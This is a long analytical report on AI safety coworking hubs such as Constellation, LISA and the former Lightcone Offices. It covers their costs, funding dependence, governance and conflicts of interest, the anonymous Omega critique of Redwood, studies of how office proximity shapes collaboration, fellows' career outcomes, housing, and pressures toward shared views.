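| Rent | $840,000 | $8,400 |
| Food and drink | $420,000 | $4,200 |
| Contractors | $60,000 | $600 |
| Lightcone staff time | $75,000 | $750 |
| Total | $1,395,000 | $13,950 |

These costs include meals for guests brought by regular users. Lightcone thought these guests raised the number of visitors by 30 to 50 per cent.

Lightcone estimated that its rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be. It had started in a WeWork, a commercial shared office, to test quickly whether people would use the space. The office was running within three weeks, whereas an ordinary lease would have taken longer to arrange and committed Lightcone for one or two years. Lightcone then spent about a year deciding where to move, and kept paying for the freedom to leave at short notice. At two-thirds of the rent, the total would have been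 about $1.1 million a year, or $11,000 per regular user.

In the online discussion of the closure, a reader trying to account for Lightcone's 2022 income put the offices' operating costs much higher, at $3 million. Lightcone's reply explained some of its other spending and did not correct that number. At $3 million a year, the offices would have cost about $30,000 per regular user.

The two figures are hard to reconcile. The offices were open for almost 20 months, so at about $116,000 a month they would have cost $2.3 million. The remaining $700,000 of the $3 million might have gone on furniture, more staff time or other property that Lightcone leased, or the $3 million might have been a budget or a grant rather than spending. Lightcone's itemised figures are the better guide to a normal year, though they may leave out some start-up costs.

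Stipends probably account for much more of the cost of a fellowship than office space does. At Lightcone's prices, five months of office space and meals would cost about $5,800 per person, while an Astra fellow receives roughly $40,000. Constellation's costs may be quite different from Lightcone's.

### Dependence and control

A funder that provides most of a hub's income can put the hub in serious difficulty by declining to renew a grant. If the £640,000 grant dates from November 2023, Coefficient Giving made a new award to LISA every eight months until March 2025. Each award gave the funder a chance to reconsider its support, so LISA's managers had good reason to think about how it would view their plans. The funder could therefore influence them without giving instructions.

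A hub can decide how to spend a grant for general support, but a grant for a particular purpose limits its choices. After the first office grant, Coefficient Giving's dated awards to LISA were all for general support. Most of its money for Constellation was for programmes and related expenses, a description broad enough to leave Constellation many choices. The public notices do not mention any right for Coefficient Giving to choose fellows or approve member organisations, but the full grant agreements might contain more conditions.

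Agreement between a hub and its funder does not prove that the funder controls the hub. Coefficient Giving classed its grants to LISA's office as part of its work to build the community of people trying to prevent global catastrophes. It presumably chose LISA because the founders already shared that goal. They might have made the same decisions with another funder's money, though possibly with a smaller office.

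Lightcone's history shows that a hub with the same funder can act independently. Coefficient Giving awarded Lightcone $3 million seven months after its leaders had closed their offices and publicly criticised the community around them. The criticism did not immediately end Lightcone's funding, though one grant does not prove that criticism never has consequences.

The funder also has reasons not to withdraw suddenly. Closing Constellation's office would disrupt many organisations the funder wants to succeed in their work, and perhaps the funder's own staff. Personal links between the funder and the people it supports may also make it harder to refuse a grant.

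Money can also affect who gets a desk when the funder plays no part in admissions. Pace said invitations to the Lightcone Offices had depended partly on whether people and organisations were in good standing in the EA and longtermist world. One sign of this was major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX, so a grant to a research group could also help its staff get into the office. Pace said such standing had "really dominated" many of his choices in the office's last year. He came to regret this because he doubted that many of the people it brought in cared about ethics or had done great work.

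## Who runs the hubs and where interests conflict

Constellation and LISA are both charities, so each has a board that can overrule or dismiss its chief executive. In April 2026, two of Constellation's four board members were its founders. Two of LISA's six trustees run other AI safety organisations, one of which has brought its fellows to LISA's office.

### Constellation after Redwood

Constellation separated from Redwood Research in the second half of 2023. Open Philanthropy still called it a project of Redwood in June. By the end of the year, a new charity, Constellation Research Center, had taken over the programme and its money.

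The charity was probably operating by August or September 2023, based on pay figures from Lucido Data. It paid co-founder James Bregan about $104,000 in 2023 and $250,000 in 2024, and another co-founder, Nate Thomas, $91,000 and $275,000. If their monthly salaries were the same in both years, Bregan was on the payroll for about five months of 2023 and Thomas for about four. The US tax authorities recognised the charity as tax-exempt in January 2024, according to Holdings. It later renamed itself the Constellation Institute.

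The two organisations continued to share a leader. Thomas ran Redwood for two years before becoming Constellation's chief executive, and in July 2024 Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas* still listed him as chair of Redwood's board. Cause IQ classes Constellation as a "subordinate organization" of Redwood, while Constellation calls itself independent. That label may only reflect how the charity first registered, and it does not show that Redwood can appoint Constellation's directors.

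Thomas had stepped down as chief executive by March 2026, when The Org's *Nate Thomas* described him as a founder and adviser. In April, Constellation's *Director of Business Operations* (2026), a job advertisement, named the president, Meghna Mann, as head of the leadership team and listed no chief executive. At the time, Nicole Ross directed the convening team, which runs events and visits. By December, Ross was interim chief executive and Mann was no longer on the staff page.

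Ross, Constellation's acting head, previously worked at its largest funder, Coefficient Giving. She probably knows people there and understands how they judge grants. She has also worked at GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, and at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs EA conferences and supports local groups. Her career does not show what she believes now or whether she calls herself an effective altruist.

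The April advertisement named four directors: Thomas, Bregan, Owain Evans and Cullen O'Keefe. Evans leads Truthful AI, a research group, and O'Keefe is research director at the Institute for Law & AI. If the board decides by simple majority, the two founders can block a decision but cannot pass one without support from Evans or O'Keefe. All four come from the AI safety field, so they can judge the work but may share the field's blind spots.

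An employee of Coefficient Giving may also have sat on Constellation's board. Its tax returns for 2023 and 2024 list an Eli Rose, who received no pay. The returns name senior and highly paid staff as well as directors, and the 2024 list includes the executive chef, according to Civic Intelligence's *Alexander Beck*. But an unpaid person listed there is more likely to be a director than an employee.

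According to Coefficient Giving's profile of Eli Rose, he is a programme director who joined the funder in 2020 and leads its grantmaking to build the community working on global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy used to call his team "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". He is probably the same person as the Constellation director named Eli Rose, though a shared name is not proof. If so, one of the funder's grantmakers was probably a Constellation director when it awarded the organisation almost $20 million in 2024. The grant notices do not show whether Rose's team handled the money, and he was not among the directors named in April 2026.

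### LISA's trustees and chief executive

LISA is both a company and a registered charity (number 1211693). Its trustees must use its money to advance education in AI safety, including through research, and to protect the public by contributing to the safe development, use and regulation of AI. These legal purposes don't mention EA or human extinction.

Open Charities lists six trustees, chaired by Charles Ciumei KC, a senior barrister. Adam Gleave runs FAR AI, which has its own hub in Berkeley, and Ryan Kidd helped found LISA and co-leads MATS. The others are Andrew Sutton, David Norman and Connor Campbell, who joined in April 2026.

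Gleave and Kidd have unusually relevant experience, but either could face a conflict of interest. For example, LISA might have to decide how much to charge MATS for using the office, or compete with FAR AI for a grant. English charity trustees must declare such interests and normally stay out of the decision, which in either example would leave it to the other five trustees.

LISA advertised for a chief executive in early 2025, at a salary of £95,000 to £125,000. The hire would report to the trustees, lead five full-time staff, raise money and coordinate admissions. LISA described an interest in AI safety, especially catastrophic risks, as "critical". It also wanted experience of raising money from funders such as Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and of maintaining a "non-partisan space" for debate. Krzysztof Bar held the post in 2026.

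LISA's founders also gave tenants a regular way to influence management through an advisory board. Its original members were Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, Jamie Bernardi of BlueDot Impact, Callum McDougall of ARENA and Henry Sleight, who built up MATS's London programme. Fox and colleagues wrote that LISA met them frequently to make sure they felt heard and had what they needed. The board could not overrule the chief executive, but LISA would have found it awkward to ignore the heads of its main tenants. It is unclear whether the board still meets.

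### Where Constellation's staff come from

Constellation's staff page listed 34 people in December 2026. The table sorts them by the earlier jobs and programmes in their biographies. "AI safety" includes research, fellowships and government work on the subject.

| Team | EA organisations | AI safety | Elsewhere | Unclear | No biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
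| Convening | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Research programmes | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Incubation, growth and talent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Operations | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 8 | 19 | 2 | 4 |

Of the two people whose cases were unclear, one had worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre with close ties to EA. The other had supported people seeking "high-impact careers", a phrase common in EA, but the biography lists no employer.

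Ross is the only person with a clear EA employer, but she has the most senior job. The operations staff came from companies such as Tesla and Allstate, from restaurants, or straight from university. Staff who deal directly with fellows, founders and visitors are more likely to come from AI safety. In the convening, research and incubation teams, eight of the 14 people with biographies had worked or trained in the field.

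This count probably understates staff contact with EA, because EA donors have funded many AI safety programmes. It also leaves out voluntary roles, such as the finance lead's seat on the board of Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that has received much of its support from EA donors.

Three of the eight have worked or done research at ERA, the Cambridge fellowship. Constellation has named ERA as suitable preparation for Astra's strategy stream, so its staff may already know some applicants or their referees.

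Sleight's career links both hubs to Anthropic. At MATS, he worked closely with its mentors at Anthropic. He was also an Astra fellow, supervised by Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez, and later joined Constellation's staff, where he now works on special projects. Constellation's recruitment page quotes him as saying that staff can work with top organisations in research, policy and "grant making". He presents easy access to funders as a benefit of the job, but critics of Constellation had treated it as a risk.

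### Omega's argument about the funder

In spring 2023, while Redwood still ran Constellation, anonymous critics calling themselves Omega published a long critique of Redwood. They wrote that two of Redwood's leaders were or had been in relationships with a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, which funded Redwood. One of Redwood's four board members was married to a different Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and another was Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive. Many Open Philanthropy staff also worked at Constellation, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space.

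Omega thought these ties might partly explain why a young organisation had received so much money. Open Philanthropy had awarded Redwood $10 million in 2021, when it had little to show beyond its founders' reputations, and another $10 million in 2022. Omega thought Redwood had too few senior researchers and had produced too little for the money.

A research group usually has to publish its results so that funders who do not know its staff can judge them. Redwood had less reason to publish because Open Philanthropy could hear about its plans through the board, the office and personal contacts. Omega feared that people so close to Redwood could not evaluate it impartially, while outsiders had too little published work to check their judgement.

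Constellation made the problem worse because Redwood controlled access to the office, and staff from Redwood's funder worked there. Omega called Redwood a gatekeeper. Research groups in the office could get to know the funder's staff over lunch, while rivals that could not get in had to rely on written applications.

Omega's main comparison, between Redwood and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, overstates how much more money Redwood had for its own work. Omega put Redwood's funding at 3.5 times that of the Center, a Berkeley research group with about $3 million a year, and argued that Redwood had not produced 3.5 times as much. But by Omega's own account, a third of the 2022 grant paid for office space for other organisations. The remaining $6.6 million or so was about 2.2 times the Center's budget. Omega also acknowledged that the two had similar numbers of people working on existential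 risk.

### Replies from Redwood and others

Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, replied that he shared many of the concerns and wanted Redwood to produce more research. Another commenter was surprised that he had not answered the points about conflicts of interest, even though he had seen them in advance.

One defender argued that funders often take seats on the boards of organisations they support, and that this is responsible. The defender said the collapse of FTX had shown the danger of investors failing to do so. This is a good defence of the board seat, since a director can inspect the accounts and challenge managers. But it does not justify letting the same person help decide on the next grant, and Omega did not establish whether the co-chief executive had done that.

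Another commenter called the personal relationships "incredibly problematic" and asked who was involved, whether the relationships had overlapped with the grants, and whether the grantmakers could have influenced the decisions. These are the right questions, but Omega's critique does not answer them.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, was glad Redwood existed and found its research promising, but said Open Philanthropy perhaps should have been more critical about the last $1 million. He also thought Open Philanthropy had neglected several excellent academics because of a bias against universities. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that she had not rejected the people he recommended, but had been slow to contact them because she was busy with applicants who had lost their FTX funding.

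Her reply suggests a simpler explanation than favouritism, which is that grantmakers have little time and can assess a familiar group more quickly than an unknown one. Neel Nanda made the related point that Open Philanthropy would probably not have given Redwood's money to other labs if Redwood had not existed. Still, when time is short, people who already know a funder's staff have an advantage, whether or not anyone intends it.

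Others objected to Omega's anonymity. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* accepts that anonymous criticism can help whistleblowers, but calls for Omega's members to disclose their funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether the critics were competing with Redwood for grants. A commenter called Oli wrote to Omega in *Omega's Shortform* that he strongly disagreed with the critique of Redwood, but he offered to give feedback on future posts. He wanted more people to scrutinise organisations in the field, especially after FTX.

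Omega's account of the relationships is probably right, since Redwood had a chance to correct it. It is much less certain that the relationships led to larger grants. FTX's charitable fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also backed Redwood, so Open Philanthropy was not the only funder enthusiastic about it. But all these funders belonged to a small community, so their decisions may not have been independent.

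### Which links remain

The separation ended Redwood's formal control of the office, and with it any direct influence a funder executive had over the office through a seat on Redwood's board. No director named in April 2026 was listed as working for Coefficient Giving. Omega did not identify the Redwood leaders who had relationships with a grantmaker, so it is unclear whether Thomas or anyone else who moved to Constellation was among them.

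Other links are easier to trace. Thomas was still on Constellation's board in April 2026, the hub's acting head once worked for the funder, and Coefficient Giving supplies some of Astra's mentors. It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving's staff still have desks in the building or pay for them.

The financial link is the most important. In its April advertisement, Constellation gave an annual budget of about $20 million and named no funder other than Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving may have no legal power to overrule Constellation's managers, but the board would find it very hard to replace that money if the two organisations fell out.

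### Complaints and appeals

Paying to use a hub does not give member organisations a vote on who runs it. Unhappy members can complain to management, approach a director or trustee, or leave. A large tenant has more influence because the hub would lose its fees and researchers if it left. At Constellation, members may also worry about losing their place in the building. *Chief Operating Officer*, an earlier Constellation job advertisement, put the selection of members under an executive who reported to the president. The advertisement did not mention an appeal.

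Omega had also heard complaints about Constellation's culture and recommended better ways to raise them. Bill, who helped run the office, replied by inviting people to email him. When Nanda suggested an anonymous form, Bill said Constellation already had one for people inside, but that it did not work well for outsiders. An anonymous form protects the person complaining, but makes an incident harder to investigate if managers do not know who was involved.

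Fellows have less power than member organisations because they leave after a few months and often need a reference. An Astra fellow can speak to a research manager, but Constellation employs that manager, runs the fellowship and controls the fellow's desk space. Anthropic and OpenAI fellows can also complain to those companies. ARENA and LASR participants at LISA can go to their own programme's staff, who do not work for LISA. But those staff need LISA's office for their next cohort, so they may be reluctant to press a complaint far.

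Regulators can intervene in serious cases. The Charity Commission can investigate LISA and remove trustees for misconduct or mismanagement, but it does not normally settle disputes between a charity and the people who use its services. California's attorney general supervises Constellation. In February 2025, Cause IQ's copy of the state register listed Constellation's registration as "delinquent", a status that bars a charity from operating or asking for donations in California. Charities usually get this status for late or missing paperwork, and Constellation may have since fixed the problem.

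## How sitting together changes whom fellows know

Fellows at a hub work, eat and attend talks alongside several hundred people, many of whom already have jobs in AI safety. Fellows will get to know only some of these people, but a single useful contact can lead to a research project or a job. Studies of other workplaces suggest that bringing people closer together creates a few new working relationships. The hubs' own figures on contacts and jobs are encouraging but have no comparison group.

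### From a desk to a job

Fellows often start getting to know people through unplanned meetings. A fellow might see the same person at the coffee machine on Monday and in the lunch queue on Wednesday, and by the next week feel able to ask them a question too small to email to a stranger. Meals help because people sit and talk together for half an hour, and seminars give them a subject to discuss afterwards. Constellation also offers Astra fellows workshops, conferences and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a possible crisis. It says the fellows will have access to more than 300 weekly visitors.

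Mentors can help fellows get to know people faster. A mentor may know who in the building has already tried a fellow's idea, and that person is more likely to make time for a colleague's fellow than for a stranger. In Astra's strategy stream, 13 of the 34 mentors work at Coefficient Giving, so a fellow's mentor may also be a grantmaker. After a few months, a mentor has seen enough of a fellow's work to write a detailed reference, and sometimes the mentor's organisation offers the fellow a job.

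Former fellows say both contacts and references helped them. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. When asked how the programme had affected their careers, 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common single answer, and the analysis's conclusion that connections and credentials mattered more holds only if the last three answers are added together. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

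Fellows who work at a hub could meet many people outside their cohort. Suppose, hypothetically, that 300 people use the office and 30 of them are fellows in one cohort. Each fellow could meet the 270 other users as well as the 29 other fellows, for a total of 299 people.

Most of these pairs will never have a proper conversation. A 12-week fellowship has 60 weekday lunches, so a fellow who eats with four people each time has 240 places to fill, too few to eat with everyone in the hub even once. If other fellows take half, 120 are left for the rest of the hub, and people the fellow already knows will take many of those. Whom a fellow meets therefore depends a good deal on where they sit and whether they usually eat with their own cohort.

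### Evidence from other workplaces

Colleagues who sit together often work together, but they may have chosen to sit together because they already got on. To test whether sitting close together makes a difference, researchers look for cases where someone else decided who sat where.

*Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) studied 251 start-ups in one of the largest technology coworking buildings in the United States. When a room became free, the managers gave it to a start-up on the waiting list, so companies had little choice of neighbours. The researchers measured the walking distance between rooms and tracked which software tools each company used on its website. A start-up was 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt a tool that another company used if their rooms were within 20 metres of each other. Companies further apart on the same floor had no more influence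 on each other than companies on different floors.

Shared kitchens and sitting areas extended this range. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, start-ups 21 to 30 metres apart also influenced each other if the route between them passed through a common area. The increase for those pairs was more than four percentage points.

The building also hosted a weekly Friday lunch for about 250 people, and their order of arrival was recorded. Start-ups with rooms near each other were more likely to attend the same lunches and to arrive within five places of each other in the queue. Similar companies mixed more, but Roche and colleagues found that companies learned most from dissimilar neighbours, provided they socialised. The lunch results are weaker evidence than the results on distance, because companies chose whether to attend.

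*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) examines a more disruptive series of moves, at the Jussieu university campus in Paris. From 1997, asbestos removal there forced laboratories to relocate, often at short notice and with little say in where they went. During the study period, the moves brought 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs.

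In Catalini's study, any two laboratories had about a 0.4 per cent chance of publishing together in a given year. Moving into the same building raised this by about 1.5 percentage points, which Catalini describes as a 3.5-fold increase. The effect took at least two years to appear and came mainly from laboratories that had worked on different topics and were unlikely to have met through conferences or journals. Moving apart had no clear effect on whether laboratories published together, which suggests that people who had got to know each other could keep collaborating at a distance.

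A single evening may be enough to start a collaboration. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, describes an experiment at Harvard Medical School with 402 participants, most of them researchers interested in a medical imaging grant. Each attended one of three evening events, where the organisers randomly assigned them to rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people. For 90 minutes they took turns presenting their ideas on posters and walking round to talk to others. Afterwards, everyone received the contact details and posters of all participants, including those in other rooms.

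Applications were due about a month later. Of the pairs who had shared a room, 0.28 per cent applied together, compared with 0.16 per cent of pairs who had been in different rooms on the same night. The rate was 75 per cent higher for pairs who had shared a room, but the numbers are small. Nineteen of these pairs applied together, and Boudreau and colleagues calculated that about 11 would have done so anyway. The main result was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 per cent, so chance may explain some of the difference.

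The Harvard effect was strongest among people in the same clinical area, whereas the Paris effect was strongest among laboratories with different interests. This may be because people can discover a shared interest in 90 minutes but need longer to understand someone else's field.

### What carries over to a hub

The coworking study suggests that the number of people at a hub is a poor guide to how many a fellow will get to know. Constellation has seven floors, and a fellow may be almost as unlikely to meet a researcher three floors away as one in another building, except at lunch or a seminar. Putting a whole cohort in one room makes it easy for the fellows to learn from each other, but they may have little to do with anyone else. Seating them among member organisations would probably help them meet more people outside the cohort.

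Sitting together may help fellows within a fellowship of three to five months, despite the two-year delay in Paris. Catalini measured published papers, which can take years to write and publish, while a fellow may need only advice or a reference. Fellows are also looking for contacts, unlike the Paris researchers, whose laboratories had to move because of asbestos. The Harvard experiment shows that people with a deadline and a reason to find partners can form teams within weeks.

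The Paris results are more encouraging about what happens after a fellow leaves. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, argues that physical proximity matters a great deal for starting and strengthening a relationship but much less for maintaining it. If so, a fellow who goes home after five months could keep many of the benefits.

Newcomers probably gain most from sharing an office. In Paris, sharing a building had no clear effect on laboratories that already read the same literature. A fellow who has completed two other programmes may already know many people at the hub, while a chemist new to AI safety may know nobody. However, the coworking study suggests that people tend to mix with others like themselves, so the chemist may need an introduction.

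If the Harvard percentages applied to the 8,100 pairs in the earlier example, about 13 pairs would work together without a shared session and about 23 with one, so the hub would add about ten collaborations. This is only a rough illustration, since a grant application is different from an AI safety project, but ten collaborations could matter a great deal to 30 fellows.

New contacts may also replace old ones. While the Paris laboratories were moving, their collaboration with new neighbours rose, but their collaboration with laboratories elsewhere on the campus fell by more. A fellow who leaves a university department for Berkeley may similarly lose touch with people outside AI safety.

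### Astra's placements and AI 2027

According to Constellation, over 80 per cent of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Their employers include Redwood Research, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the British and American governments' AI institutes, and METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do. Constellation does not give the cohort's size, explain how it traced former fellows, or define an AI safety role. The definition matters most at AI companies, where a job may involve both safety and making models more capable.

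A larger problem is that nobody knows what these people would have done without Astra. The programme looks for talented applicants who already want a full-time job in AI safety, so the result could come from who was admitted rather than what happened to them afterwards, which is called a selection effect. If 60 per cent of them would have found such a job anyway, Astra raised the figure by 20 percentage points. If 80 per cent would have, it made almost no difference to whether they entered the field, though it might have helped them find better jobs or find them sooner.

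Before the asbestos removal on the Paris campus, laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times more likely to collaborate than those in different buildings. During the moves, when laboratories had much less choice of neighbours, the difference fell to 14 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the original gap probably existed because laboratories that wanted to work together had arranged to be close. Simple comparisons can therefore mislead, and Catalini found a real effect only by following the same pairs before and after they moved.

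Astra's best-known success is AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 that describes how AI could rapidly overtake human abilities. Two first-cohort fellows, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra. During the programme they began writing a scenario that became AI 2027, and they later helped found the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now leads. Lifland and Dean call Astra "really important" for them.

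This is good evidence that the fellowship led to a lasting collaboration, but weaker evidence that the office did. Lifland and Dean seem to have met Kokotajlo through the programme rather than through a chance meeting in the office. They might also have found each other without Astra, since few people were writing detailed forecasts of advanced AI. Working in the same building may still have made the scenario better or quicker to write, because many people nearby could criticise it.

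Two other former fellows describe a similar route. Michael Chen worked with METR during Astra and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Aryan Bhatt worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, later got a job there and now runs a team. Bhatt, Lifland and Dean have since become Astra mentors, so later fellows can now draw on contacts from the first cohort. Martin Soto, who went on to the UK AI Security Institute, credits the office more, where he had "endless conversations" with his mentor and everyone else.

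Constellation expects someone who spends five months there to benefit more than from doing the same work elsewhere. Some fellows on the company programmes work remotely, so Constellation could test this by comparing their later contacts and jobs with those of fellows in the building. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who stay at home may have families or visa problems that also affect their careers. A better test would be to assign desks in the building at random and record who later worked together. This would cost very little and would separate the effect of sitting near someone from the effects of the stipend, the mentor and the selection process.

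### ARENA's surveys at LISA

ARENA publishes the most detailed figures on fellows at LISA. Its seventh course ran there from 5 January to 6 February 2026 with 29 participants. ARENA surveyed all 29 before the course and on the last day, so its main results do not depend on who chose to reply. The surveys used ratings out of ten, multiple-choice questions and open questions.

Participants rated how far being at LISA in person had contributed positively to their experience. The average was 9.9 out of ten, with 26 people giving a ten and three a nine. They mentioned lunchtime conversations, chance meetings with researchers and the variety of work going on around them. One said they had learned far more than expected from other participants during meals and pair programming. Another doubted that they would have succeeded remotely.

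When asked an open question about the most valuable thing they had gained, 12 of the 29 participants mentioned personal connections in the field, 14 mentioned technical skills, 12 mentioned confidence to work on AI safety, and six mentioned better career prospects. Although 41 per cent of participants mentioned connections, ARENA reports the figure as 26 per cent because it divides by the 46 points that people raised. These answers show that many people valued their new contacts, but not how many contacts they had made or whether those contacts worked for LISA's members or belonged to their own cohort.

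The figures on jobs are more modest. On the last day, four participants were in a hiring process for a technical AI safety job, and one of them attributed this directly to doing ARENA at LISA. Another 24 or 25 (the report gives both figures) were applying for such jobs or planning to. Asked whether the course had put them in a stronger position to do this work, participants gave an average score of 9.1 out of ten. It was too early to know whether they would succeed, and a follow-up after six or 12 months would be more useful.

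ARENA's participants were also unusually likely to look for such jobs. The program chose 34 people from about 370 applicants, and one of its two main criteria was how likely they were to work on AI safety rather than on AI in general. It advertised mostly in places where people already knew something about the subject. Applicants who narrowly missed a place might have applied for just as many jobs that spring.

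ARENA arranged many of the contacts itself. Its speakers included researchers from Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, and participants could talk one-on-one with former students who now worked in the field. Staff also used daily feedback to pair people with the classmates they worked with best. Most of these activities could have taken place in an ordinary teaching room, though speakers may have been more willing to come because they already worked at LISA or had other people to see there.

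Ratings also vary between cohorts in the same office. Participants rated their overall enjoyment of the January course at 9.7 out of ten. ARENA reports an average of 8.8 from 26 participants for the next course, held at LISA in May and June 2026. The people, teaching and course material may all affect these scores, so a high rating doesn't directly measure what the office contributed.

LISA has less precise evidence about its longer-term users. Fox and colleagues wrote that residents had gone on to jobs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK government's AI institute and universities, but gave no numbers. Many residents were experienced researchers who could probably have got such jobs while working from another office.

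### Few new projects at Lightcone

Ben Pace, who helped run the Lightcone Offices, wrote in Lightcone's announcement of their closure that he was disappointed they had produced few new collaborative projects except "between people who already had a long history". He also thought people had put little effort into helping each other grow, partly because they socialized elsewhere. He named a few exceptions, including a series of mathematics talks and the teams working on shard theory, an account of how AI systems might acquire values.

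Pace knew the office well and had no obvious reason to play down its achievements. But he gave no count of projects, and a manager may not hear about every paper that starts with an office conversation. Before the closure, he interviewed the leaders of the three organisations based there and 13 other people, for an average of about 45 minutes each. He said he learned of several positive effects from these interviews.

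The offices may also have closed too soon. Pace wrote his assessment roughly 17 months after they opened, while in Paris new neighbours took at least two years to start publishing together. Some collaborations that began at Lightcone could have produced results only after he judged them.

Feedback from MATS alumni over roughly the same period was more positive. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a survey, 63 per cent of 72 respondents from cohorts between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023 had met research collaborators through the programme. The response rate was 46 per cent, so about 157 people must have received the survey. Even if none of the non-respondents had met a collaborator, about 29 per cent of all recipients would have.

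Some of these cohorts used the Lightcone Offices, but the survey does not necessarily contradict Pace. Fellows may have met collaborators in their own cohort or through their mentors, while people from different organisations in the office mostly kept to themselves. These accounts suggest that an organised programme creates more working relationships than a shared office alone.

Pace wanted something closer to a continuous festival, with workshops, retreats and other events for different groups, and perhaps a small office for independent researchers. The Harvard experiment gives this idea some support, since structured conversation there seems to have produced results within weeks. Lightcone's events venue, Lighthaven, is closer to what he described. It has only about 10 to 20 permanent residents, and Lightcone says it is more selective about whom it supports but "a lot less insular" than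 the old offices.

LISA's founders also recognised that existing relationships matter. Fox and colleagues wrote that support for individual researchers should mostly go to those who already had mentors or collaborators, or whose records were so strong that they would work well with new ones. This is a sensible way to avoid supporting isolated researchers who achieve little, but it gives the most help to people who already have contacts.

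### Housing

Some programmes give fellows a place to live as well as a desk.

| Programme | Office | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting Fellowship | Constellation | Constellation covers the cost |
| Astra Fellowship | Constellation | Not a listed benefit |
| ARENA | LISA | ARENA provides it; the January 2026 cohort lived in one building |
| LASR Labs | LISA | Not a listed benefit; participants receive money for living expenses |

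Astra fellows have to pay rent from their stipends, and those new to Berkeley may well share a house with other fellows, even though the programme does not arrange it.

Lightcone leased at least two properties under the name "Lighthouse". When it announced that the offices were closing, Pace told members that Lighthouse 1 had already closed, Lighthouse 2 would stay open for a few more months, and the system would end when the leases did. He did not explain what the Lighthouses were. They were probably shared houses for people connected with the offices, though they could have been extra workspace.

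ARENA used to book separate Airbnb properties around LISA, but in January 2026 it housed all its participants in Staycity Dalston, a block of serviced apartments near the office. This cost slightly more, but participants liked the quality of the accommodation and the chance to relax together after the course. ARENA plans to keep housing cohorts in one place.

Living close together helps people become friends. Roche and colleagues cite Festinger, Schachter and Back's 1950 study of a housing community, which found that distances of only about seven to 27 metres strongly affected whether residents became friends. Shared housing would also address Pace's complaint that an office leaves out most of people's social lives.

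Fellows who live only with their own cohort meet no one new at home, because they already know each other from work. Evenings together also leave them less time for people from other programmes and for Londoners who have nothing to do with AI. This kind of housing probably makes fellows' friendships closer and their social circles narrower. A house that mixed several programmes would bring in new people, though nearly all of them would still work on AI safety.

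Shared housing can also widen contacts by letting fellows attend who otherwise might not, even if most of their neighbours are from the same course. A fellow from abroad may be unable to find or afford a room for five weeks, and a free apartment near the office would make it easier for them to come.

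## How shared offices shape what fellows think and say

People who work in the same hub may end up with similar views about AI. The hub may have admitted people who already agreed, its members may have persuaded one another, or those who disagreed may have learned to keep quiet. Omega, the anonymous critics of Redwood, complained about pressure to conform at Constellation. Lightcone's leaders worried instead that newcomers learned how to get ahead without taking on the values behind the work.

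### Three routes to agreement

Suppose a new fellow has lunch with five researchers, and they discuss when AI will be able to do the job of a researcher at an AI company. All five expect this within two years. The fellow arrived in Berkeley thinking ten years was more likely.

If fellows agree mainly because of who is admitted, this fellow is an exception, and most newcomers would have said two years when they applied. This is plausible at Constellation, since Astra's strategy stream favours people who already know a lot about catastrophic risks from AI.

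The fellow would be persuaded if one of the researchers described a result the fellow had not seen, and the fellow changed the forecast after asking hard questions about it. Research offices exist partly for this, and the new forecast may well be better. But if all five researchers learned the argument from the same source, the fellow may hear it five times and treat it as five separate pieces of evidence.

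Disagreeing can also be risky, even if nobody makes a threat. One person at the table might later write the fellow a reference, and another might work for a funder. So the fellow, who still thinks ten years is more likely, nods or changes the subject. The others then assume everyone agrees, and the next person with doubts has even less reason to speak.

A hub could check whether fellows' views have changed, or only what they say around others, by asking for anonymous forecasts on arrival and again three months later and comparing them with what the fellows say openly.

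| Main cause of agreement | Private forecast on arrival | Private forecast three months later | What the fellow says at lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Two years | Two years | Two years |
| Persuasion | Ten years | Closer to two years | The same as in private |
| Costly disagreement | Ten years | Ten years | Two years, or nothing |

Deference would complicate the results, because a fellow may adopt a forecast because a respected person holds it, without being able to defend it. This is often sensible for a beginner, but ten people who defer to the same expert add no evidence beyond that expert's opinion. The survey would therefore need questions about fellows' reasons as well as their forecasts. ARENA already surveys its participants at LISA before and after the course, so adding a few questions would take little extra work. None of the hubs is known to have run a survey of this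 kind.

### What prominent people around Constellation expect

Some of the researchers who endorse Constellation on its website belong to groups with alarming public forecasts. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) describes an update that the AI Futures Project published on 10 November. The group's consensus was that an AI able to match an AI company's researchers would arrive in 2027 if development stayed on its current path. Such a system could then help make itself more capable.

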